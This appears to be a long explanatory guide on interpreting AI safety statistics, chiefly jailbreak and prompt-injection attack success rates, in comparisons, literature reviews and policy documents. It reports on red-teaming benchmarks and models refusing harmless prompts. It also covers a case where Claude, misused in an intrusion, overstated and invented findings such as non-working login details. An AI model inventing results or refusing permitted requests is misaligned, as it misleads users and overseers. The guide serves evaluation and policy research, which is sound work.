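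They also checked the ten prompts on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force during the study. Answering one prompt would clearly violate the policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be fine. Many of the borderline prompts ask whether the model *can* do something, such as write scripts for calling constituents, without giving details of the campaign. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks succeeded over 80% of the time in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. The audit covers only one category closely and depends on the auditors' reading of the policy, but readers can check the ten verdicts because the paper explains each one.

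Harmless prompts in a test can reverse the order of two models' success rates, even when both models face the same prompts. Suppose a test has 70 harmful prompts and 30 harmless ones. One model answers 14 of the harmful prompts and all of the harmless ones, for a success rate of 44%. Another answers 21 of the harmful prompts but only 10 of the harmless ones, for a rate of 31%. The second model looks safer because it refuses more harmless prompts, even though it answers more harmful ones.

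Comparisons between categories can also mislead, because the prompts in one category may be easier than those in another. A model might fail on 60% of prompts about fraud and 30% of prompts about weapons for this reason alone. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice's test in one subject and a graduate's test in another. Most prompt lists are not a fair sample of what real users ask in each category. If they were, comparing the rates would make sense, because they would show how often the model goes wrong in practice.

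### Giving every method the same number of calls

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, August 2026) proposed a rule for counting and limiting an attack's tries. Every response that the attack requests from the tested model counts as one call, including refusals and practice runs. All methods get the same maximum number of calls, and the testers report the success rate at every number of calls up to that maximum.

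They retested 11 published methods this way. The table gives the results for four of them on 100 harmful requests, averaged over five models.

| Method | 1 call | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

TAP beats Best-of-N at 5 calls, ties it at 30 and loses at 100. PAIR does worst of the four with one call, overtakes Best-of-N by the fifth, then falls behind again. A researcher who reported only one column could truthfully present either TAP or Best-of-N as the stronger method. He and colleagues also resampled the requests for two of the models to see whether a few unusual ones had produced the results. The curves kept their general shape, but they caution against reading much into small differences at any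 one point.

The proposal holds constant one of the three test conditions that most often differ, the one that is easiest to count. It doesn't cover multi-turn conversations, and it ignores response length, price and the work of preparing prompts. Some methods also use a second AI model to write their prompts, which adds to the price, so He and colleagues report those calls separately. They have an interest in the outcome, because the same paper introduces a new attack and uses the rule to show how efficient it is.

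A shared limit may also be unfair to methods designed for a different one. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a benchmark of published attacks, keeps the settings from each method's original paper and reports the average amount of text processed alongside the success rate. In a comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, one method led another by 64% to 32% under the original settings, which allowed the first up to 25 responses per goal and the second only one. When both had at most five, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. But the lower limit also removed four of the first method's five separate searches, so the new result doesn't simply show what it achieves with fewer tries. Reporting the whole curve, as He and colleagues do, at least lets readers find the success rate for the number of tries that matters to them.

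A shared limit also doesn't correct for the judge's mistakes. If those mistakes were independent, a false positive rate of 1% could by itself produce a success rate of 63% over 100 calls.

### When a rough comparison is good enough

Few published rates meet all of these standards, but someone choosing between two chatbots still has to pick one. Promptfoo suggests treating rates with missing details as "directional, not comparable". That is sensible if something other than the test's design probably explains why one rate is higher, which depends on the size of the gap and what the tests had in common.

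A large gap is good protection against judge error when each goal gets one response. If two systems have the same true rate, the gap between their reported rates is

α × (difference in TPR) + (1 − α) × (difference in FPR).

This is a weighted average of the two differences, so it can't be larger than the larger one. In the example of systems A and B, both differences are 14 points, so the false gap is 14 points whatever the true rate. For the judge's errors alone to produce a 60-point gap, its TPR or FPR would have to differ by at least 60 points between the systems. That might happen with a crude keyword search, but almost certainly not with a judge that people have checked on both systems.

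Small false positive rates are no longer negligible when each goal gets many tries. Over 50 tries, false positive rates of 0.1% and 1% would produce false success rates of about 5% and 39.5%. Even a large gap between two success rates could also come from different counting rules, since the same method can score 1% with one try and 98% with 392.

Some large differences persisted when researchers varied the test. He and colleagues ranked eight methods, and ReNeLLM came first at every number of calls they listed. Of the three models that Nguyen and colleagues attacked, Vicuna had the highest average success rate under all three judges, even though the judges disagreed about which attack worked best. The gap between DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1-preview in the Cisco test is probably also real, because both models faced the same 50 prompts and people verified the jailbreaks.

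Sharing a protocol also helps, but Chouldechova and colleagues show that it is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. If a developer trains a new version of its model on the test prompts, the test will no longer measure the old and new versions equally well. Someone measuring toxic speech in Canada must use different prompts in English and French, but can still compare the results if both sets use the same definition of toxic speech. A comparison under a shared protocol is most convincing when the tester runs both systems at about the same time, allows few tries, and has people check a sample of responses from each.

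Even then, a rough comparison supports only a ranking. If Model Y's 60% and Model X's 23% came from such a test, a writer could call Model Y easier to jailbreak with those prompts, but not "2.6 times as dangerous".

### A short decision procedure

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations to people who run tests. They should define what they are measuring, choose estimands that support the comparison they want to make, check that answering the prompts would really break the rules, and report the judge's error rates separately for each system and attack method, with corrections where these differ much. Someone who has only the published numbers can work through similar questions:

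1. Write down the claim that the comparison is supposed to support. "Model X resists this attack better than Model Y" needs much less than "Model X is safer".
2. Compare the number of tries and the rule for counting a success. If they differ, stop, with one exception. More tries can only raise a rate, so if the system with fewer tries already has the higher rate, the order is safe as far as counting is concerned.
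3. Compare the prompts. If the lists differ, stop, unless both are fair samples of the same kind of request. If they match, read about twenty prompts and ask whether a sensible model would refuse them.
4. Compare the attack, the settings and the version of each system, including any filters. A difference here is acceptable only if it is what the comparison is about.
5. Compare the judges. If they differ, look for human checks of both. If there is only one judge, look for its error rates on each system. Without them, trust only a large gap from a test with one or very few tries.
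6. Calculate an interval for each rate. If the intervals overlap heavily, treat the systems as tied.

If the comparison fails at any step, the writer can still report both numbers, each in its own sentence with the conditions under which it was measured. Readers are likely to compare them anyway if they appear in the same column of a table.

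## Using a safety statistic in a literature review

A literature review puts results from many different tests side by side, and later authors often cite the review instead of the tests. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), by the neurologist Steven Greenberg, shows what this can do to a medical claim. It traces the belief that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscles produce and are injured by beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease.

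### How citation turns a hypothesis into a fact

Greenberg collected every English-language paper in the PubMed index that addressed the belief and mapped which papers cited which. The network had 242 papers and 675 citations, and 220,553 citation paths supported the belief. A path is a chain of citations leading from a later paper back to an earlier one, and the number of paths grows much faster than the number of papers. Suppose three reviews cite one laboratory test, four later reviews each cite all three, and five reports each cite all four of those. Those 35 citations create 60 paths from the reports back to the test, but the evidence is still a single test.

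Greenberg named three ways in which the belief gained authority that the evidence didn't support:

- Citation bias. Authors cited the papers that supported the belief and neglected those that refuted or weakened it.
- Amplification. Papers with no data on the question repeated the belief. Reviews do this by their nature, since they report other people's data.
- Invention. Authors turned a hypothesis into a fact just by citing it. This happens, for example, if one author writes that a protein may injure muscle and the next cites that paper as showing that it does.

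He also used a freedom of information request to obtain grant proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The proposals contained the same distortions, and applicants sometimes used these to justify their requests for money.

The papers with the most authority were less independent than they looked. Four of them came from the same laboratory, and two of those used the same data without citing each other, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a blog about academic publishing. (The same post got the disease wrong. It described the belief as being about the muscles of Alzheimer's patients.)

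Greenberg studied one belief, so his counts don't show how common the problem is, but researchers have found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation network of 72 papers on an operation that removes bowel cancer from the lungs. An article questioning whether the operation works had only two citations in that network. The review calls the other side "believers", so it is plainly not neutral. *Selective citation in scientific literature* found that, in research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, papers that concluded it was harmful were 1.5 times more likely to be cited than papers that didn't.

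The 85% figure for DeepSeek lost its "It has been reported" in much the same way.

### From one model to "AI"

Another distortion, particular to AI research, is presenting a result about one model as a result about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how often this happens. They searched OpenAlex, a catalog of academic work, for papers published between January 2022 and the start of April 2026 that matched keywords about language models. Of the 112,303 records they found, 18,574 evaluated a language model, in fields such as medicine, law and education. An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts (95% interval 47% to 58%) framed their conclusions in terms of AI as a category instead of the specific models tested. This became more common over the period.

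Researchers usually test models that are less capable than the best ones available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, they compared the models tested with the highest-scoring model publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points, and it grew by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

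A reviewer who quotes the 10.45-point gap should also quote the smaller gap among papers that stated when the testing took place. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full did so, so for most papers the date is an estimate. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. Researchers who state their dates may be more careful in other ways too, or the estimated dates may be too late, which would make the tested models look more outdated than they were. Either way, researchers tend to test models that are behind the best available, but how far behind is much less certain than the headline figure suggests.

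The audit covers tests of what models can do in applied fields, so the 52.5% isn't a rate for safety papers. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't rerun any tests, so they don't know whether a newer model would have changed a paper's conclusion. It is hard even to guess how a newer model would change safety results, because it may refuse more harmful requests but may also give more useful help when it doesn't refuse.

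Still, a reviewer who works from abstracts will often copy a claim about AI that rests on one or two models. The full paper may also omit details missing from the abstract. Only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether the testers had turned reasoning on, although that setting was associated with a large difference in Grok's results in Cisco's test. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, to fill such gaps.

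### Popular benchmarks and the code behind them

Reviewers also have to decide which tests to include, and an easy way is to choose widely cited benchmarks. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined what citations correlate with, using 31 safety benchmarks published between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and November 2024. The benchmarks covered jailbreaks, hallucination and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads). Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run each benchmark's public code, stopping if it still didn't work after four hours, and the team kept the better result.

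The abstract reports that 39% of the benchmark "repositories" ran without modification, but only 27 of the 31 benchmarks had public code. No whole number out of 27 rounds to 39%, while 12 out of 31 does, so the percentage seems to count the four benchmarks without public code as failures. Among those with public code, the share would be 44%. The difference is small, but a reviewer who repeats the 39% should know what it is a percentage of.

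Chu and colleagues found that benchmarks by more prominent authors received more citations, as did benchmarks whose code ran as published. They found no link between citations and coding standards, such as the score from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors and poor style. More prominent authors didn't write measurably better code either.

The study covered only 31 benchmarks, so it could easily have missed a moderate link. Citations are also an imperfect measure of use, and untidy code can still produce correct results. The finding therefore isn't evidence that popular safety benchmarks are wrong. But a reviewer shouldn't take hundreds of citations as a sign that somebody has checked a benchmark's code.

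Code that fails to run may cause more trouble for reviews than untidy code. Some benchmarks depend on OpenAI's Python library without specifying a version. Changes in version 1.0 of the library could stop those benchmarks from working, and each research team had to make its own repairs. Two papers that name the same benchmark may therefore report results from different tests, and a review that lists those results together will hide the difference.

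### Three cells from one table

Reviews can also mislead readers when they compress results into a table. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety. It also scores ten well-known models from 0 to 1 on seven indicators, including capability, resistance to attack and privacy. A dagger marks 13 of the 70 base cells as estimated. Ulurmak and Kurban describe the table as an illustration, decline to rank the models, and warn that results from ten models are imprecise. But later authors like to copy this kind of table because it gives one tidy number for each model.

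Three of its cells show what can go wrong:

| Cell | Value in the survey | What other sources report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, "1-attempt ASR" | 0.95 | Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time |
| Claude Opus 4.5, "100-attempt ASR" | 0.37 | Attacks succeeded 63% of the time |
| Gemini 3, "100-attempt ASR" | 0.35 | No matching figure; some rivals of Claude had rates as high as 92% |

The first two values are correct, but their column headings are misleading. The survey subtracted each attack success rate (ASR) from 1 so that higher values would be better in every column. The caption explains that higher is better. An author who copied the value and its heading without the caption would report that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeed 95% of the time on the first attempt, about twenty times the real figure.

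The underlying numbers almost certainly come from a test by the security company Gray Swan, whose results Anthropic published in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. Gray Swan used prompt-injection attacks that had already worked on several models. The card shows the results in two charts, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives them in text. One chart covers instructions hidden in outside material, while the other adds direct attacks and jailbreaks and has higher rates. The Decoder doesn't mention which chart it used, so a reviewer would have to check the card.

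The Gemini value has no dagger, so a reader would take it for a measurement, but the survey labels it "estimated" in a second table, which lists the values' sources. According to VentureBeat, Google's model card for Gemini 3 gives no absolute success rates for repeated attacks, so there may be no published figure to check the estimate against. The Decoder reports that models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had attack success rates as high as 92% in Gray Swan's test, but it doesn't say which model had that rate. If the 92% was for Gemini 3 Pro after 100 attempts, the value in the table would be 0.08 on that test instead of 0.35.

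The second table labels eight of the ten values in the 100-attempt column as estimated, though only Grok 4's value has a dagger. Across all seven indicators, it labels 27 cells as estimated and 5 as mixed. Ulurmak and Kurban explain that the labels and the daggers record different things, because some values combine reported and estimated parts. That explains the mixed cells, but it does not seem to explain the 100-attempt column.

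The difference matters because the two highest values in the column, for Llama 4 (0.52) and Mistral Large 3 (0.48), are both estimates. Someone who copied the column could report that Llama 4 withstands repeated attacks better than Claude Opus 4.5, based on an estimate for Llama 4 and a measurement for Claude.

Even the confirmed cells depend on which test the survey used, because different tests can give different, legitimate results for the same model. Anthropic's system card also reports tests with an attack program that adapts to the model's responses. Against Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent with extended thinking, the program succeeded 10.0% of the time within 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer without added safeguards, the rate was 28.6% in standard mode and zero with extended thinking. Cisco measured 11.16% over longer conversations. On the survey's scale, these results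 would be 0.90, 0.71, 1.00 and 0.89 instead of 0.37.

Reviews should also include the notes that qualify the survey's statistics. Models that only their developers control scored higher than downloadable ones on a composite safety score, 0.66 against 0.50, a gap that most researchers would call statistically significant. But the composite includes transparency and auditability. On the four behavioral indicators alone, the gap is smaller and no longer significant, and for resistance to 100 attempts it almost disappears. The correlation between capability and resistance to 100 attempts is 0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.53 to 0.74, so the true relationship could be positive, negative or absent. That interval doesn't account for the uncertainty in the resistance values, most of which are estimates.

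### A procedure for reviewers

For the 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban followed stricter rules than their table suggests. They recorded an attack result together with the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts. If a paper left these out, they kept only a narrower claim in words. A reviewer can build on those rules as follows:

1. Record the test conditions beside each number, including the settings and the exact versions of the model and the test code. If a condition is missing from the source, write "not stated". If too many are missing, drop the number and describe the finding in words.
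2. Mark which of the four levels of checking the number has reached. Put this in words in the same cell or sentence, because symbols such as daggers get lost in copying. If there is no measurement, leave the cell empty. An estimate looks too much like data.
3. Keep results from different protocols in separate tables, and don't average them. The conditions for comparing two success rates apply to every pair of rows in a table.
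4. Count repeated citations of one test as one piece of evidence. Before writing that several studies agree, trace each of them to the test it relies on. Citations may not be enough to reveal the overlap, as the two papers from one laboratory in Greenberg's network show, so compare the prompts, the sample sizes and the dates as well.
5. Date every claim, using the date of the test if the source gives one. The review's own figures need dates too. *EvalSafetyGap* counts 373 studies in its main text and 58 in an appendix, because the appendix predates a search of two more databases in July 2026.

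Following these steps, a reviewer might write: "In a test by Gray Swan that Anthropic published in 2025, strong prompt-injection attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt and 63% with 100 attempts. We found no independent replication." This is longer than "0.95", but another author can copy it without misstating the result.

None of this corrects for citation bias. A reviewer also has to search for papers that failed to reproduce a result or criticized its method, and these may have few citations. It helps to look through everything that cites the original result instead of relying on the references in earlier reviews.

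Checking several hundred studies this way would take months. A reasonable compromise is to check every number in the review's abstract, conclusions and tables, since later authors will copy those, and to describe the other results without numbers.

### Whether to include preprints and company reports

Some reviewers avoid part of the work by accepting only peer-reviewed papers. The argument for this rule is that someone other than the authors has at least read the paper, the text is less likely to change, and companies can't use the literature review to spread their marketing. The rule is also simple, and the reviewer can't bend it to favor a preferred conclusion.

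A rule of citing only peer-reviewed results would exclude much of the evidence on AI safety, because the newest models often have only a system card and some preprints. Waiting for journals would widen the lag that Gringras and Salahshoor measured. Peer review is also a weak check on numbers, as the fabricated references in accepted conference papers show.

Excluding one kind of source can also bias a review, because researchers and developers have opposite interests. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that researchers may never publish their failed attacks and developers may omit attacks they never ran. A review without company reports would overrepresent alarming results, and one based mainly on system cards would underrepresent them.

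The alternative is to include everything and label it. Ulurmak and Kurban kept system cards, policy documents and similar sources apart from the 373 studies and used 11 of those sources for context. However, later authors drop the labels. The reviewer also has to keep checking any unreviewed work they include. In a late update to their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban screened 16 new records and had to exclude one because it had been withdrawn.

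For most reviews of AI safety, including unreviewed sources and labeling them seems better than leaving them out, provided that no conclusion depends on a single unverified number. A review that averages results should show the average with and without the unreviewed sources. A large difference between the two would be worth reporting as a finding.

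## Using a safety statistic in a policy document

Policy documents use statistics to recommend action, so a wrong number may lead to a bad law. A briefing for a minister has less room to describe test conditions than a literature review, and the people who act on it seldom open the footnotes. The writer often has to choose between preprints and reports from the companies that the proposed policy would regulate.

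### How much AI policy writing relies on preprints

Suh, Bang and Han (2025), in *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, searched the Web of Science database for papers containing the words "AI" and "policy". They then counted the papers that cited at least one preprint on arXiv:

| Region | 2015 | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 of 108 (2.8%) | 154 of 541 (28.5%) | 545 of 1,082 (50.4%) | 580 of 1,535 (37.8%) |
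| Europe | 6 of 124 (4.8%) | 121 of 551 (22.0%) | 466 of 1,140 (40.9%) | 633 of 1,647 (38.4%) |
| South Korea | 0 of 9 (0%) | 23 of 93 (24.7%) | 109 of 243 (44.9%) | 125 of 296 (42.2%) |

The study counted papers that cite at least one preprint, whether they cite one or fifty, so it would be wrong to shorten its result to "preprints rose from about 5% to 40% of citations". If every paper had 40 references, and each reference had an independent 1.2% chance of being a preprint, about 38% of papers would cite at least one. Real preprint citations cluster in certain papers, so their share of all citations is probably well above 1.2%, but these counts aren't enough to calculate it.

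The 2015 percentages are based on nine papers in total. The search terms are also loose, so they probably caught technical papers that have nothing to do with government and cite arXiv heavily. In machine learning, a "policy" is the rule by which a trained agent chooses its actions. Suh and colleagues link the rise to the COVID-19 pandemic and the release of ChatGPT, but the biggest one-year jump in the United States, from 8% to 31%, came in 2018, before either event. Their text also does not always match their tables. It gives Europe's 2024 rate as 48.1%, but the table gives 38.43%, which is the correct result of dividing 633 by 1,647.

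All of these are academic papers. For documents that regulators receive, the best evidence comes from Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026). *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* examined 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from US federal agencies. Of the 4,451 citations to research articles, 1,867 (41.9%) were to preprints. Unlike the other study's figure, this is a share of citations, so a writer shouldn't treat it as the next point in that study's trend just because both are near 40%.

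A language model extracted the citations. On a hand-labeled test set, about four-fifths of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of the citations present. The sample also leaves out comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. The sample shows what people sent to the agencies, which may differ from what the agencies used. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

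### Company evidence in the International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for the *International AI Safety Report*, a shared summary of the science, after the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) covers evidence published before December 2025 and makes no policy recommendations. Experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations reviewed a draft, as did industry reviewers, including some from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writing team decided what to do with their comments.

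The report includes company evidence but marks it with an asterisk. A reference gets one if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors are at such companies. The asterisk also appears with the reference number in the main text, so readers can quickly see how much of a passage depends on industry.

Most of the evidence cited on cyberattacks has an asterisk. One table judges whether AI has contributed to four types of threat, and 11 of its 14 different sources have asterisks, including all eight in the rows on stealing data and developing attacks. Companies see the misuse of their own products, so there may be little else to cite. The writers drew cautious conclusions from these sources, judging that AI's contribution to the rise in data theft appeared limited.

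The labels have gaps, though. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind most current language models, has no asterisk, although six of its eight authors listed Google as their affiliation. The rule also doesn't count funding, and it excludes papers with exactly half of their authors at companies. A missing asterisk is therefore weak evidence that a source is independent.

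According to the report's section on cyberattacks, "one AI developer" reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people involved only at critical decision points. This figure is now common in policy debate. The sentence is careful in most respects, since it gives a date, covers one case and attributes the claim to the developer with "reported". But it doesn't name the developer, so readers have to look up the reference, and it leaves out how effort was measured. Effort could mean hours of work, commands sent or steps completed, and these could give very different percentages.

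The developer, Anthropic, applied the figure only to the operation's tactical work in its own account. It also reported that Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including login details that didn't work. Anthropic had mixed interests in telling the story, which was embarrassing because its safeguards had failed but also advertised a capable model and a company able to catch spies. Outsiders can't recompute the percentage without Anthropic's logs.

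The report weakens this hedge in the box of key information at the start of the section. The box states that at least one real-world incident "has involved the use of semi-autonomous cyber capabilities", but doesn't mention that this was a developer's account. Busy readers are likely to read only the box.

A second cyber statistic changed more, even though neither of the references behind it has an asterisk. According to the main text, an AI system in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organizers had introduced. According to the executive summary, it found 77% of "the vulnerabilities present in real software". Nobody could calculate that percentage, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities real software contains. The key information box adds that the result put the system in the top 5% of over 400 mostly human teams. But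 the main text describes a DARPA final in which the competitors used AI systems, so the box may combine two contests.

Bengio and colleagues worked with over 100 experts and went through several rounds of review. The main text is accurate about the denominator, but other people copy the summary.

### The charge against the UN panel

The United Nations has a separate group of experts for the same purpose, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. Within days, a blog post accused the panel of passing off a company's marketing as science.

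The flyingpenguin post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* is about a box on dangerous cyber capabilities on pages 35 and 36 of the report. According to the post, the box takes its claims about Anthropic's Mythos model from references 16, 17 and 72. The first two are Anthropic pages, one from its red team and one announcing Glasswing, a program that gave selected partners access to the model. The third is a blog post from Mozilla, one of those partners. According to the critic, the report also warns on page 15 that companies design the methods for evaluating their own safety.

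This charge gives the page and reference numbers, so anyone can check it in a few minutes. A writer who wants to repeat it should check it first, and should also look for a correction or a reply from the panel. Otherwise the writer would be relying on one interested source, which is what the critic accuses the panel of doing. The critic had been disputing Anthropic's claims since April, and uses the post to promote their own summary of the subject and to complain that the panel didn't cite their earlier work.

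If the post describes the box correctly, the three references are close to being one source, though they still have a little value as confirmation. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, so it is better placed than almost anyone to know whether a reported flaw in Firefox is real. It is much less able to judge whether Mythos is more dangerous than other models, unless it also tried the others. So a partner's post might support a sentence about particular bugs, but not one about a new level of danger.

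The critic's other main charge is that the panel left out contrary evidence. In April 2026, the security company AISLE reported that it had used eight models that anyone can download to reproduce Anthropic's showcase bugs, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. The critic considers the panel's claims about that flaw disproven.

That goes too far. By the post's own account, the box says that the flaws were previously unknown and had survived decades of human review. Both statements can be true even if a cheaper model can find the same flaws afterwards. The reproduction is evidence against the idea that only the most advanced models can do such work, but its strength depends on how much help the cheaper models had. Recognizing a flaw in a few preselected lines is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system. AISLE also has an interest, since it sells security.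 Still, the panel is supposed to record scientific disagreement, so if it left out a public challenge to one of its examples, it should have included it.

The critic proposes a rule for the panel's next report: no claim about capabilities should enter a UN assessment "on vendor citation alone". If applied strictly, this rule would have excluded the 80–90% figure and most of the table on cyber threats from the *International AI Safety Report*.

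Later documents can make the two assessments look like independent support for each other. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, cites both in a single footnote. If the critic is right about the box, both drew important cyber evidence from Anthropic, so a writer who cites both on that subject may be relying on one company's claims alone.

### How much proof a rule should need

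The argument over sources stems from an older one about how good the evidence for a regulation has to be, and US presidents have taken different positions on it. In a 2021 memorandum, the Biden administration told agencies to use the "best available science and data". The Trump administration withdrew that memorandum and later asked, in a 2025 executive order, for science that is reproducible and transparent. A company's unrepeated test could be the best available evidence on a new model and still fail the 2025 standard.

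People who want strict standards worry that weak ones let companies write the law. Regulators depend on technical information that AI companies are best placed to produce. The companies also control much of the data and computing power needed for research, fund academics, and sponsor conferences. Tran and colleagues review this argument and trace it to work on the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. In one version, called information capture, companies gain control over regulatory decisions by submitting large volumes of complicated material. In another, technical claims about AI safety steer governments toward voluntary standards that suit the companies.

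The flyingpenguin post suggests that an alarming number can serve a company's interests as much as a reassuring one. It treats Anthropic's warnings about Mythos as advertising, because a model that is dangerous to every computer network is also an impressive product.

Tran and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in the public comments and found little. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organizations supplied significantly more research and legal sources. This is good evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with citations through public comments. The study doesn't cover private meetings or lobbying, and it sorts evidence by who submitted it, so a company's preprint cited by a charity counts as the charity's evidence.

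The opposing argument is that strict standards of evidence also serve companies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell make it in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They don't dispute the value of evidence, but argue that regulators who demand too much of it before acting will systematically neglect some risks, especially those that are hard to study from outside. Companies decide who can examine their systems, so a company that prefers no regulation can withhold access and then point out that the evidence is thin. The paper's examples are tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries called for more research to delay rules. The paper also cites an essay titled "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst" from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm and large investor in AI.

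Experts convened by the Oxford Martin School and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that scientific rigor favors peer-reviewed research, but that relying on it excludes the most current information, which companies hold. This is part of a broader problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

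Both sides appeal to the history of tobacco, and both can do so fairly. Tobacco companies paid for research that suited them and insisted that independent research was inconclusive. The two sides agree that companies have too much control over the evidence, but disagree about what a government should do in the meantime.

Part of that disagreement is about costs. Suppose that a rule costs *C* whether or not a risk is real, and prevents harm worth *H* if it is. If the probability that the risk is real is *p*, the rule is worth having when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or

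*p* > *C*/*H*.

If *H* is 20, a reporting requirement that costs 1 is worthwhile if the risk is more than 5% likely, while a ban that costs 15 is worthwhile only if it is more than 75% likely. These numbers are invented, but they show why a single standard of proof for all regulation makes little sense. One unverified test may be enough to justify asking companies for more information, but far too little to justify banning a product.

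The formula leaves out the option of waiting, which the sides disagree about more deeply. A short delay may be sensible, even for a cheap rule, if better evidence will arrive next year anyway. But if companies control access and nothing forces them to grant it, next year's evidence may be no better. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* is most convincing on this point. Its argument is weaker for risks that outsiders can study with an ordinary account or a downloaded model, such as whether a chatbot answers harmful requests, because independent tests are cheap and a government can pay for some.

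### Requiring companies to produce the evidence

The most promising approach is to make producing evidence the law's first requirement. Casper and colleagues argue that early AI regulation should aim mainly at finding and studying risks. Salaudeen and colleagues propose a narrower requirement. Before anyone deploys an AI system in a critical area such as healthcare, its developer would have to state which capability claims its tests are meant to support and explain why the tests are valid evidence for them.

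This should appeal to both sides, whose views appear to be close. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites both the paper by Casper and his coauthors and an article in *Science* by Rishi Bommasani and others that favors evidence-based policy. Casper and Bommasani were both in the writing group for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

A duty to produce evidence would leave some problems unsolved. Salaudeen and colleagues want the developer to explain why its test is valid, but the number would stay unverified until someone outside the company recomputed it or reran the test. The duty could also produce large amounts of paperwork that nobody at the agency has the time or skill to read, which is what people worried about information capture fear most.

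Some evidence can't be public. Bengio and colleagues note that developers withhold some results of tests on biological weapons because the details could help an attacker, and that researchers who study the subject may risk breaking national security laws or treaties. A regulator with the right clearances could still examine these results in private. The public document would then have to state that the regulator had checked a figure that readers can't check. This is less satisfying than open data but better than taking the developer's word.

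### A drafting procedure

Most policy writers can't wait for such a law, because they have to make a recommendation by a deadline using the number they have. The following steps are for writers who have already traced that number to its source and know what it measured.

**1. Match the sentence to the level of checking.** The four levels of checking call for different wording:

| Level reached | Wording that fits |
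|---|---|
| The producer has reported the number, and the writer hasn't read the source | None. Read the source or leave the number out |
| The writer has read the source | "Company X reported that…" |
| Someone independent has recomputed it from the data | "Company X reported that…, and a recalculation by Y gave the same figure" |
| An independent team has rerun the test | "Tests by Company X and by Y both found that…" |

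Verbs such as "revealed", "confirmed" and "showed" are justified in the last two rows at most. Even the last row supports only a sentence about what the teams tested.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* cites GRADE, a framework for health decisions that rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. A health panel can therefore urge people to act on weak evidence while admitting that it is weak. AI policy writers could do the same when they are tempted to make the evidence sound stronger to match their recommendation.

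**2. The main text should name the statistic's producer and state the producer's interest.** A footnote or an asterisk isn't enough. "One AI developer reported" is better than nothing, but "Anthropic, which sells the model, reported" lets readers judge for themselves. This takes only a few words, and writers should include them even when they trust the producer. Statistics from critics, rival companies and government agencies need the same disclosure.

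**3. Every sentence that gives the percentage should state what it is a percentage of**, including shortened versions. The summary and the press release need the most care, as the House committee's 85% figure for DeepSeek showed. The writer can check this by searching the finished document for the number and comparing every sentence that contains it, which would have caught the two versions of the 77% figure.

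A policy document should give a safety statistic's date along with its denominator. For example, a writer who cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* to say that no fully autonomous cyberattacks have occurred should add that the report's evidence ends in November 2025. Otherwise, a reader in late 2026 will take the claim as current.

**4. The writer can halve the number and reread the recommendation.** If the recommendation no longer makes sense, it depends on the exact value, and the writer needs stronger evidence or a more modest recommendation.

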